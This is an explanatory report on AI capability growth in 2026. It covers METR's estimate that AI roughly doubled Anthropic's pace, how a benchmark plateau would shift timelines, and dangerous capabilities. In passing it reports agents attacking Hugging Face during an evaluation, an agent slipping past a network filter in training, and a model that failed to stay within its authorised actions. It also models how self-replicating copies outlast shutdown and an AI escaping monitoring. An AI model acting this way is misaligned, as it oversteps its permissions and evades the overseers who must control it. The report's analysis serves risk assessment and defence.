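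The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all its evidence, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

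The estimate depends partly on which models are included. According to Infobae, Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7, and METR got a higher one because it added newer, unreleased models. But Luisa Rodriguez said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that METR had tried different statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out certain models, and almost every version still came out at around twice the old rate.

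METR attributes perhaps 80% of today's acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project estimate that if progress is twice as fast as before, AI's share of the increase alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. They calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

The case for AI as the main cause rests partly on ruling out other explanations. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. The case also draws on Anthropic's researchers, who said Claude had sped up their work a lot. One credited it with promising discoveries because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The share of Anthropic's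 research work that Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, also rose from almost none early in 2026 to about a quarter by August.

Some of this evidence comes from informal Slack polls, in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these polls very little weight. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individual tasks twelvefold doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

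The timing also only partly fits the idea that AI caused the acceleration. The acceleration seems to begin in October 2025, around when Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours. But models take months to develop and train, so the ones Anthropic released that autumn must have come mostly from earlier work. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and its 80% estimate applies only to the present. AI may therefore be sustaining a faster pace that something else started.

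Another problem, METR warns, is that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, the period METR used for comparison. That would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But the index may not capture all of the acceleration. AI's scores on maths tests haven't started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

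### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones relied on redacted evidence.

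The redactions make some conclusions much harder to check than others. The public version includes the index scores, so anyone can fit a different line to them, and several people have. But most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate is missing, and Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind METR's finding that no major bottleneck is likely to stop progress over the next year. One Anthropic researcher's favourite explanation for the acceleration appears only as a "redacted non-AI factor", so readers can't tell whether it is trivial or a serious alternative to METR's explanation.

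According to Rodriguez, METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. METR's view deserves some weight because it had far better access than any other outsider and its own staff hadn't expected much acceleration. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The public has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR thinks is ideal.

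Anthropic has since reached a similar conclusion. It had set itself the threshold of AI speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, it reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. In its later filing for a stock-market listing, it said it had crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models. This isn't independent confirmation, because Anthropic and METR were looking at much of the same data.

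### A jump at Mythos

Toby Ord reads the index scores differently. Anthropic used a much bigger training run for its Mythos models than for their predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

METR's recent trend line rises by about 29 points a year, so the old one must have risen by about 15. At 1.4 times the old rate, Anthropic would gain about 21 points a year. The jump would then account for the other eight points of the past year's growth, or about half a year of progress at the old pace.

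dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways to see how well the scores fit different explanations. A jump alone didn't work, because the later models were still above the line. But a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted quite well. Since researchers need time to make use of a better model, dprkay also tried starting the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which gave 1.69 times.

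These refits fall between Ord's estimate and METR's, and all are within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much of the past year's progress will recur. If eight of the 29 points came from a single large training run, Anthropic can't expect to gain them again next year without another leap of that size.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the index scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. He is right that Ord's refit doesn't refute METR, but the refit does show that the public evidence by itself supports a milder conclusion than METR's.

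METR's finding that training compute didn't start growing faster makes it harder to explain why Mythos Preview was so much better than Claude Opus 4.7. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have used about as much compute as the long-term trend would predict, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used much less. In that case, Mythos looks like a jump mainly because Anthropic was also releasing smaller models around the same time.

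OpenAI's figures show that its pretraining also improved. Zvi notes that OpenAI's measure of how well models predict text began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. This could be a one-off gain from larger training runs, but it could also come from better methods, and OpenAI's next internal model scores even better.

dprkay also mentions a less interesting possibility, that the error bars are very large and the apparent bend is noise. An index made from benchmarks may also tend to produce straight lines, because people write new benchmarks in response to what current models can do. Both are reasons to doubt any precise date or slope. The tentative conclusion dprkay draws is that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old rate.

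### Catching up, or spending more

Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with other companies' models rather than with earlier Anthropic models. METR says this could be because Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, or because its older models were less tuned to the tests than its competitors' were.

The public scores somewhat support the idea that Anthropic was catching up. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have about the same score. If Anthropic had started level with its rivals and gained 29 points in a year while they gained 15, it would now be 14 points ahead. Either Anthropic started well behind, or OpenAI has recently sped up too, or much of Anthropic's lead is in models it hasn't released. The AECI may also not be on quite the same scale as Epoch's index. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli looked at public data expecting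 to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

Greater spending could also explain some of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies can spend more in other ways. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor. Companies are also paying much more to run agents for their own staff. OpenAI says its median researcher's daily use of AI, measured at list prices, rose 62% between September and October, and the daily use needed to rank among the heaviest tenth of users more than doubled.

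Spending can't keep growing 62% a month for long, since that would be a more than 300-fold increase in a year. dprkay thinks OpenAI can afford only a few more doublings even if its real costs are a tenth of list prices, though more efficient agents might add a few months. Fast-growing revenue could pay for some of the increase.

This explanation partly overlaps with METR's, because money spent on agents pays for AI to do research. They differ in what happens once the budget stops growing. If better models make each dollar of research go further, progress can stay fast on a fixed budget. If the gains come mainly from running more agents, progress will slow when the company can't afford to add more.

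### What the next models should show

The explanations imply different results for Anthropic's next models. The table converts the slopes above into doubling times for the 80% horizon, using Naam's rule of five points per doubling. The conversion assumes that Anthropic's index is on the same scale as the ECI.

| Explanation | Index growth over the next year | Approximate doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
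| AI's help with research keeps growing | More than 29 points | Under 2 months and falling |
| AI's help stays at its present level | 29 points | 2.1 months |
| Mythos was a jump, followed by Ord's smaller bend | 21 points | 2.8 months |
| Mythos was a jump and nothing else changed | 15 points | 3.9 months |
| Anthropic was catching up | Close to its rivals' pace, about 15 points | About 4 months |
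| Growing budgets for agents and staff | 29 points at first, then fewer as budgets level off | 2.1 months, then longer |

METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months is between the two jump rows. The figure is only weak evidence against a doubled pace, because it covers every company's public models and includes the time before October 2025. A faster pace inside Anthropic could also take a while to show up in public. If the company is gaining 29 points a year and keeps releasing its models after about the same delay, its public scores should soon grow at that rate too.

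Telling METR's estimate from Ord's will take several models, because after six months their lines would be only about four points apart. One unusually large or small model could move the result by that much, as Mythos did. A fair test would compare models of similar size, or at least report how much compute each used.

Anthropic's two model families offer an earlier clue. By dprkay's fit, the Opus models have recently been improving by about 35 points a year, and the larger Mythos models by 27 to 29. If both rates continued, Opus would soon overtake Mythos, which would be odd for a smaller model of the same generation. Anthropic may be training Opus on Mythos's outputs, which would let Opus improve quickly until it had nearly caught up. Opus should then slow to the Mythos rate. If Mythos starts improving faster instead, that would suggest Anthropic's progress is still accelerating.

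## What a plateau would do to timelines

METR's trend has only bent upward so far, but the doubling can't continue forever. How much a flat stretch should change timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability) depends on its cause. The chart could look much the same whether METR had run out of hard enough tasks, growth in AI companies' inputs had slowed, agents had met a kind of work they couldn't learn, or companies had stopped training or releasing their best models.

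### Why the line might go flat

METR was already running short of hard tasks in early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a suite is this close to saturation, METR may be able to say only that each new model's horizon is at least 16 hours. A series of such lower bounds looks like a plateau whether or not AI is still improving. Forecasters should then keep their dates but be less sure of them, because they have lost one of their few ways to measure progress.

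If growth in inputs slows, AI progress itself slows. Mother Jones points out that the gains of the last few years came with huge infusions of money and computing power, which may not continue. In the compute-slowdown model described earlier, horizons keep growing at a lower rate, so the trend line would become less steep but not flat.

Agents could also stall while budgets keep growing and the tests still have room for higher scores. This would be the best evidence that current methods don't lead to agents that can work for months. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks people use much the same skills on a project of a few months as on one of a few years, but that the skills for a day's or a week's work aren't enough for several months. If so, agents are most likely to get stuck between a week and a few months. How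 long the plateau had lasted would be little help in predicting when it will end, since that depends on when someone discovers what is missing.

Evaluators can check for a worn-out test in the ways described earlier. They have a harder time telling slower growth in inputs from a barrier, because only the companies know how much compute went into each model.

### Pauses and shelved models

OpenAI held back its own models several times in 2026. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI later paused for two weeks the reinforcement-learning training of models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

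On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

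These events would be hard to see on METR's chart. At METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months, a two-week pause amounts to about an eighth of a doubling, while the confidence interval for Mythos Preview is 2.7 doublings wide. OpenAI also soon had another model to offer, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was among the leaders on the Epoch index in November. The blogger therandomarchivist reports in *2027* that OpenAI classified the model as having "High" self-improvement capabilities.

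A training pause delays AI that can work for months, though perhaps by less than the length of the pause if researchers keep looking for better methods. If a company only withholds a finished model, the public chart goes flat while the company's internal models keep improving. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of the models in METR's assessment between July and October 2026. All three were unreleased when METR published its report in November, and Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes them as better than any model the public had seen.

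The lag between public and internal models can become large. Suppose public models have a horizon of 40 hours and trail internal ones by six months. At METR's November pace, the internal horizon is then about 127 hours, or three quarters of a working month. If companies then released nothing for a year but continued their research, the public horizon would stay at 40 hours while the internal horizon passed 1,200. People outside the companies would see a plateau while agents became able to do months of work.

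A longer, industry-wide pause is possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in September. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. If companies stopped, all later dates would slip by roughly the length of the pause, but the pause would be no reason to think the remaining work was harder than expected.

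### How much later?

The table shows how the date of a milestone depends on the doubling time. The first two columns of dates start from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in May 2026. A working month is 3.4 doublings from there, and a working year is seven. The last column starts from the second-hand estimate of 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September, which is just over two doublings short of a working month.

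| Doubling time | Working month, from 16 hours | Working year, from 16 hours | Working month, from 40 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 14 months (mid-2027) | 28 months (September 2028) | 8 months (May 2027) |
| 8 months | 27 months (August 2028) | 56 months (end of 2030) | 16 months (January 2028) |
| 12 months | 41 months (autumn 2029) | 84 months (spring 2033) | 25 months (autumn 2028) |

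All these dates are for 50% success on tasks like METR's. They also depend on the starting point, and an error in the human times as large as the one ErnestScribbler considered would move the dates in the bottom row by more than a year.

A temporary halt affects later milestones differently from a lasting slowdown. If horizons have been doubling every four months, stand still for a year and then resume that pace, agents starting from 16 hours reach a working month after about 26 months and a working year after 40. If the doubling time instead changes permanently to eight months, they reach a working month after 27 months but a working year only after 56. A forecaster who sees the trend flatten can therefore estimate the effect on the next milestone long before knowing the effect on more distant ones.

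### If agents stopped at a working week

On METR's curve, with Mythos Preview's slope, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete about 80% of eight-hour tasks, but only 23% of month-long tasks, 10% of three-month tasks and 3% of year-long ones. If its risk of a fatal error stayed constant throughout a task, it would complete only about 6% of month-long tasks and about one in 6,000 three-month tasks.

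A plateau at 40 hours would also be far below the milestones that forecasters care about. Greenblatt's forecast starts from 80% success on month-long tasks, which on METR's curve requires a 50% horizon of about 860 hours, or 4.4 doublings above 40. In 2025, he thought it would probably take more than a year from that point, and perhaps two, before AI could do all the engineering in AI research. Choosing the research directions as well would take another three to 18 months.

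Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks that the longer a task is, the easier it is to split up, which is a reason to think that a halt at 40 hours would leave less work undone. In the extreme version of this argument, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others.

Completing 80-hour tasks "consistently" means succeeding more than half the time. An 80% success rate on them requires a 50% horizon of 250 to 410 hours, which is roughly three doublings above 40 hours rather than one. Cotra also doubts that the extreme version is right. Splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months, and an agent stuck at 40 hours would usually fail at it.

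A plateau would leave even more real work that AI couldn't do, since the 50% time horizon on OpenAI researchers' own requests was only about two hours in October.

### What GPT-5 did to one forecast

Forecasters have not yet had to respond to a plateau, but GPT-5 disappointed some of them in August 2025. Greenblatt had thought the longest time horizon could plausibly reach eight hours by then, but METR put GPT-5's at about 2 hours 20 minutes. He concluded that progress in 2025 was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

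Dividing his forecast into periods shows where the probability went:

| When AI fully automates AI research | Before, early 2025 | After GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% |

He moved ten percentage points of probability out of the next few years, putting half of them in the four years after that and the rest later still. If 2029 arrived without full automation, the chance he assigned to getting it in the following four years would be 33% under the old forecast (25/75) and 35% under the new one (30/85). After the disappointment, he thought a burst of progress in the near future was less likely, but his view of the early 2030s hardly changed.

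A plateau should have a similarly lopsided effect, mostly weakening forecasts for the next few years, because those require nearly everything to go right. Greenblatt calculated that horizons would have had to double every 96 days on average to reach 80% success on month-long tasks by the start of 2028. Even a short plateau makes such a schedule impossible, while a forecast of 2035 can allow for a year or two without progress. Second Thoughts found the same asymmetry in METR's first results, concluding that they revealed little about AGI except that the most aggressive forecasts were probably wrong.

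But a real plateau would probably change forecasts for the 2030s more than GPT-5 did. Greenblatt's 2033 figure fell so little partly because horizons were still growing at or above the old rate, which made him more confident that progress would continue and hadn't levelled off soon after GPT-4. A plateau would remove that reassurance. If compute growth slows for good, each year of the 2030s will bring less progress than the years before it, and anyone who expected AGI to come from ever larger training runs should lower their probability of AGI in that decade as well. A pause on safety grounds would not be a reason to lower it.

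A commenter on Greenblatt's post asked whether he was reading too much into a single release, since OpenAI may have wanted a small, cheap model that matched its competitors while it developed better ones. Later events partly support this objection. Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days, which would have meant reaching two working weeks around the start of 2028. At METR's November rate, starting from 40 hours in September, they would reach that length around the end of 2026.

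### Forecasts that moved the other way

Most of the recent surprises have made timelines shorter. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Claude Opus 4.5, the leader at the time, had a horizon of about five hours. She had extended the long-run trend, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case the recent faster pace was real. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was only one doubling short of her median with ten months left. In March, she guessed that the year would end above 100 hours.

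If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of 40 hours in September, the trend would reach about 85 hours by the end of December. Her January forecast would then be almost two doublings too low within a year, because she had treated the faster pace as only a possibility. Her March guess would be a little high.

The AI Futures Project has revised its timelines in both directions. Its December model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because it projected less help from AI along the way. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his by a similar amount.

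Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts again because of METR's report on Anthropic. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's own median had been around 2030. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

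They reached these dates in several ways. Extrapolating either the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgment or the share of Anthropic's research that AI has taken over gives a date in the second half of 2027. Extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the cases in which AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, gives February 2027.

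The methods agree, but they are less independent than they seem, because nearly all of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. When a result is that unlikely under a model, either the model or the evidence may be wrong, and Anthropic has redacted most of the evidence. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

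### A panel that expects AGI in 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a larger group, surveyed in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. These dates exclude the cases in which AGI doesn't arrive this century, so the year by which the typical expert gives it a 50% chance of arriving is later than 2050.

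The panel's forecast differs from AI Futures' partly because of how the panel defines AGI. The panel's AGI must do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas a superhuman AI researcher needs to be good only at AI research. But AI Futures also forecasts the automation of all white-collar work, which is close to the panel's AGI, and that forecast is still about two decades earlier than the panel's. The experts also answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic. The Institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

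A plateau would barely change a median AGI forecast of 2050, since that forecast already implies little chance of AGI in the next few years. An expert who had expected steady progress for a decade might still push the date back if a lasting shortage of chips or money caused the plateau.

### Who should change their mind

A plateau should change a forecast more if the forecast relied heavily on the benchmark trend. Suppose an optimist and a sceptic consider the same two possibilities. In the first, the current trend leads to AI that can fully automate AI research, with a 90% chance that it arrives within four years. In the second, full automation requires a new discovery and has a 5% chance of arriving each year. The optimist gives the first possibility an 80% chance and the sceptic gives it 10%, so they put the chance of full automation within four years at 76% and 26%, respectively.

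Suppose the line now goes flat, and both the optimist and the sceptic think this is four times as likely if the trend doesn't lead to full automation as if it does. The optimist's chance for the next four years falls to 54%, and the sceptic's to 20%. But if the line went flat only because METR ran out of tasks, that would have happened whether or not the trend leads to full automation, so neither should change their estimate.

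Witkin is close to the sceptic, since he thinks METR's benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will transform the economy. A plateau on it should barely change his view, and he couldn't consistently claim that it vindicated him. Naam should also update little, because he bases his view on companies' records of real work. A plateau in those records would be much stronger evidence for him.

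Someone who predicted when AGI would arrive by extending the trend line should revise that date a lot if progress plateaus. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* used the recent pace to estimate a median of about three years until AGI. A complete stop would undermine that estimate, but a modest slowdown wouldn't, because the forecast already included one.

The AI Futures forecasters used to be in the same position, because their original model used METR's horizons to estimate how much progress full coding automation would take. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they looked for other methods because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated programmer, or whether any finite one does, and because people disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up. They now also use companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers,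 and they based their move to 2027 mainly on METR's findings inside Anthropic. A flat public chart might therefore change their forecast very little, especially if companies were withholding models. They should move their dates much later if progress across Anthropic's next few internal models slowed to its 2024 pace.

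## What a plateau would mean for dangerous capabilities

A plateau would delay AI that can do months of work alone, but many of the harms people fear from AI involve much shorter tasks. Suppose time horizons stopped growing at about a working week because agents had stopped improving, rather than because METR had run out of hard tasks. The safety benefit would depend on whether a dangerous task takes longer than a week, whether an attacker can keep trying, and whether AI can already do the task.

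### Persuasion in fourteen minutes

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first, participants rated how much they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. In later experiments, it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and raised more than three times as much money for charity.

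AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

None of this requires a long horizon. A canvasser would need a working month to hold about 700 conversations of this length, while an AI company can run them all at once. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, though, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Lasting influence may therefore take repeated contact, which means more short conversations rather than harder ones. The experiments didn't test planning a campaign over several months, which might need a longer horizon.

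### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network to see whether agents could carry out a whole cyberattack. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at that limit.

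In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI points out that later versions of a model can be noticeably more capable even when the company hasn't released a new model.

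The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders, and the agents already had access to the network and were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The results therefore show that AI can take over small, poorly defended networks, but not that it can take over well-defended ones.

AISI also estimates time horizons from a larger set of tasks that test separate cyber skills. In November 2025, it put the doubling time at eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

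These tasks could no longer reveal much about a plateau either. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited agents to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

OpenAI went further in its assessment of GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability, one level above the "High" rating of its earlier models. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

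- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

Neither condition includes a task length or a success rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on a widely used browser and an operating system, in which human experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours. It took 29 hours to succeed against a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 to succeed against the official release. These figures are Astra's running time, not the time a person would need.

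Outside testers at the security company Irregular found clearer limits. Astra solved 86 of their 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it failed against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A plateau could still delay AI attacks on targets like these, though AI can already attack weaker ones.

### Sixty tries at 5%

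A 50% or 80% horizon can make an agent look less dangerous than it is, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each try has a chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5% chance per try, 60 tries succeed about 95% of the time.

An agent can have a 5% chance of completing tasks much longer than those it can do reliably. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks was about three hours. With the slope calculated earlier, its predicted chance of success falls to 5% for tasks that take about 510 hours, or three working months. If the risk of a fatal error is constant throughout a task, the chance of success falls to 5% at about 69 hours. Both figures are extrapolations, but even the lower one is more than 20 times the 80% horizon.

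Irregular's tests show a similar effect on a smaller scale. Across ten long attack scenarios, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average but solved nine scenarios at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27% of attempts but solved six at least once.

However, METR's data show that repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, so real tries aren't independent. The table shows how much this could matter when the average chance of success is held at 5%.

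| Reason for the 5% average | Chance of success with 60 tries at one target | Chance of at least one success across 60 targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every try has a 5% chance | 95% | 95% |
| Half the targets are impossible, and tries at the rest have a 10% chance | 50% | 95% |
| The agent always succeeds against 5% of targets and never against the rest | 5% | 95% |

If repeated tries against the same target tend to succeed or fail together, a spy who wants one organisation's secrets may never get them, but a criminal who will accept any victim can move on to the next.

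An attacker may also get only one chance, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders. Suppose that each failure gets the attacker caught with probability d, and that the attacker otherwise keeps trying. The overall chance of success is then

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With a 5% chance per try, the chance of eventually succeeding is 51% if d is 5%, 21% if d is 20%, and 5% if every failure rules out another try. An AI that tried to escape from a closely monitored computer might get only one try. Monitoring can therefore prevent a lot of harm even if it never stops a first attempt.

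### Many agents instead of one long run

Agents can divide up a search, such as looking for flaws in a large program, and only one of them has to find something. In its browser and operating-system tests, OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents, copies that work on parts of a job. If all 64 had run for the full 29 hours of the first browser attempt, they would have done 1,856 agent-hours of work, nearly a working year. A lead agent still has to combine their findings, but no single agent has to stay on course for a year.

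Parallel agents help less when each step depends on the last. In AISI's simulated attack, 32 agents couldn't split the 32 steps among themselves, but each could attempt the whole attack. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 76% of the time. At 60%, that rises to 97%.

An attacker's budget can partly make up for an agent's limited horizon. AISI has found that letting agents use more computing power changes both how capable they appear and how fast frontier capabilities seem to advance. Irregular estimated that each success with Astra cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol. If costs kept falling during a plateau, attackers could afford more attempts even though the models were no better.

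### Eight weeks in a biology lab

A person who uses AI to help make a biological weapon would manage the long project themselves, remembering what happened last week and deciding what to do next. The AI would only have to answer questions.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of help in a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that modelled the process of making a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours, nearly a working month. Half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 and the internet, and the other half only the internet.

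In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). So few people finished that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

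Studies of shorter work found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure.

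Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day and never asked a model to work alone for eight weeks, so the results don't show that AI's help runs out as projects get longer. Participants often had trouble getting accurate answers, and they found YouTube more helpful than any single model. More accurate answers or better ways to teach manual skills could increase the danger even if AI's time horizon stayed the same. Because the trial used models from mid-2025, it may underestimate how much models from late 2026 would help.

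OpenAI reserves its Critical rating in biology for the ability to help experts design new pathogens. Astra scored below the provisional threshold on all four tests OpenAI now uses for this ability. On one of them it scored 0.528, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529, although it was far better than Sol at cyberattacks. Dangerous abilities can therefore improve at very different rates, and a plateau in software horizons would be weak evidence of a plateau in biology.

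### Copies that outlast each other

To self-replicate, an AI would have to copy itself to other computers and keep running without permission. Transformer reports that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the abilities needed for this were improving fast. Making a copy might be a short task, but avoiding shutdown for months seems like a long one.

However, a population of copies can last much longer than any one of them. Let R be the average number of new copies each copy makes before someone shuts it down. The population tends to grow if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. A copy with a 5% chance of being shut down each day lasts 20 days on average, so if it makes a new copy every ten days, R is 2. If defenders raise the daily chance to 20%, the copy's average life falls to five days and R falls to 0.5.

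A plateau would therefore delay self-replication only if making a copy took longer than agents could manage. Otherwise, the spread would depend mostly on how quickly people find and stop the copies. Identical copies also share weaknesses, so a defence that works against one may work against all. Tests of replication skills can't measure R, because R also depends on those defences.

### AI research would be delayed most

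A plateau would most affect the full automation of AI research, which requires agents to choose research directions and pursue them for months. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI couldn't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

OpenAI's tests on shorter research tasks also show useful but incomplete ability. Astra solved 78% of 41 debugging problems that came from the company's own experiments and had taken its researchers hours to days. This score was below OpenAI's provisional threshold for High self-improvement capability, the rating that GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly received later.

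But AI can speed up research without automating it. METR attributes most of Anthropic's roughly doubled pace to AI, which mainly works as an assistant. That assistance would remain during a plateau, though it would stop improving when the models did.

| Capability | Does it need a horizon of months? | Position in late 2026 | Effect of a plateau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuading people in text conversations | No | Already reached | Hardly any |
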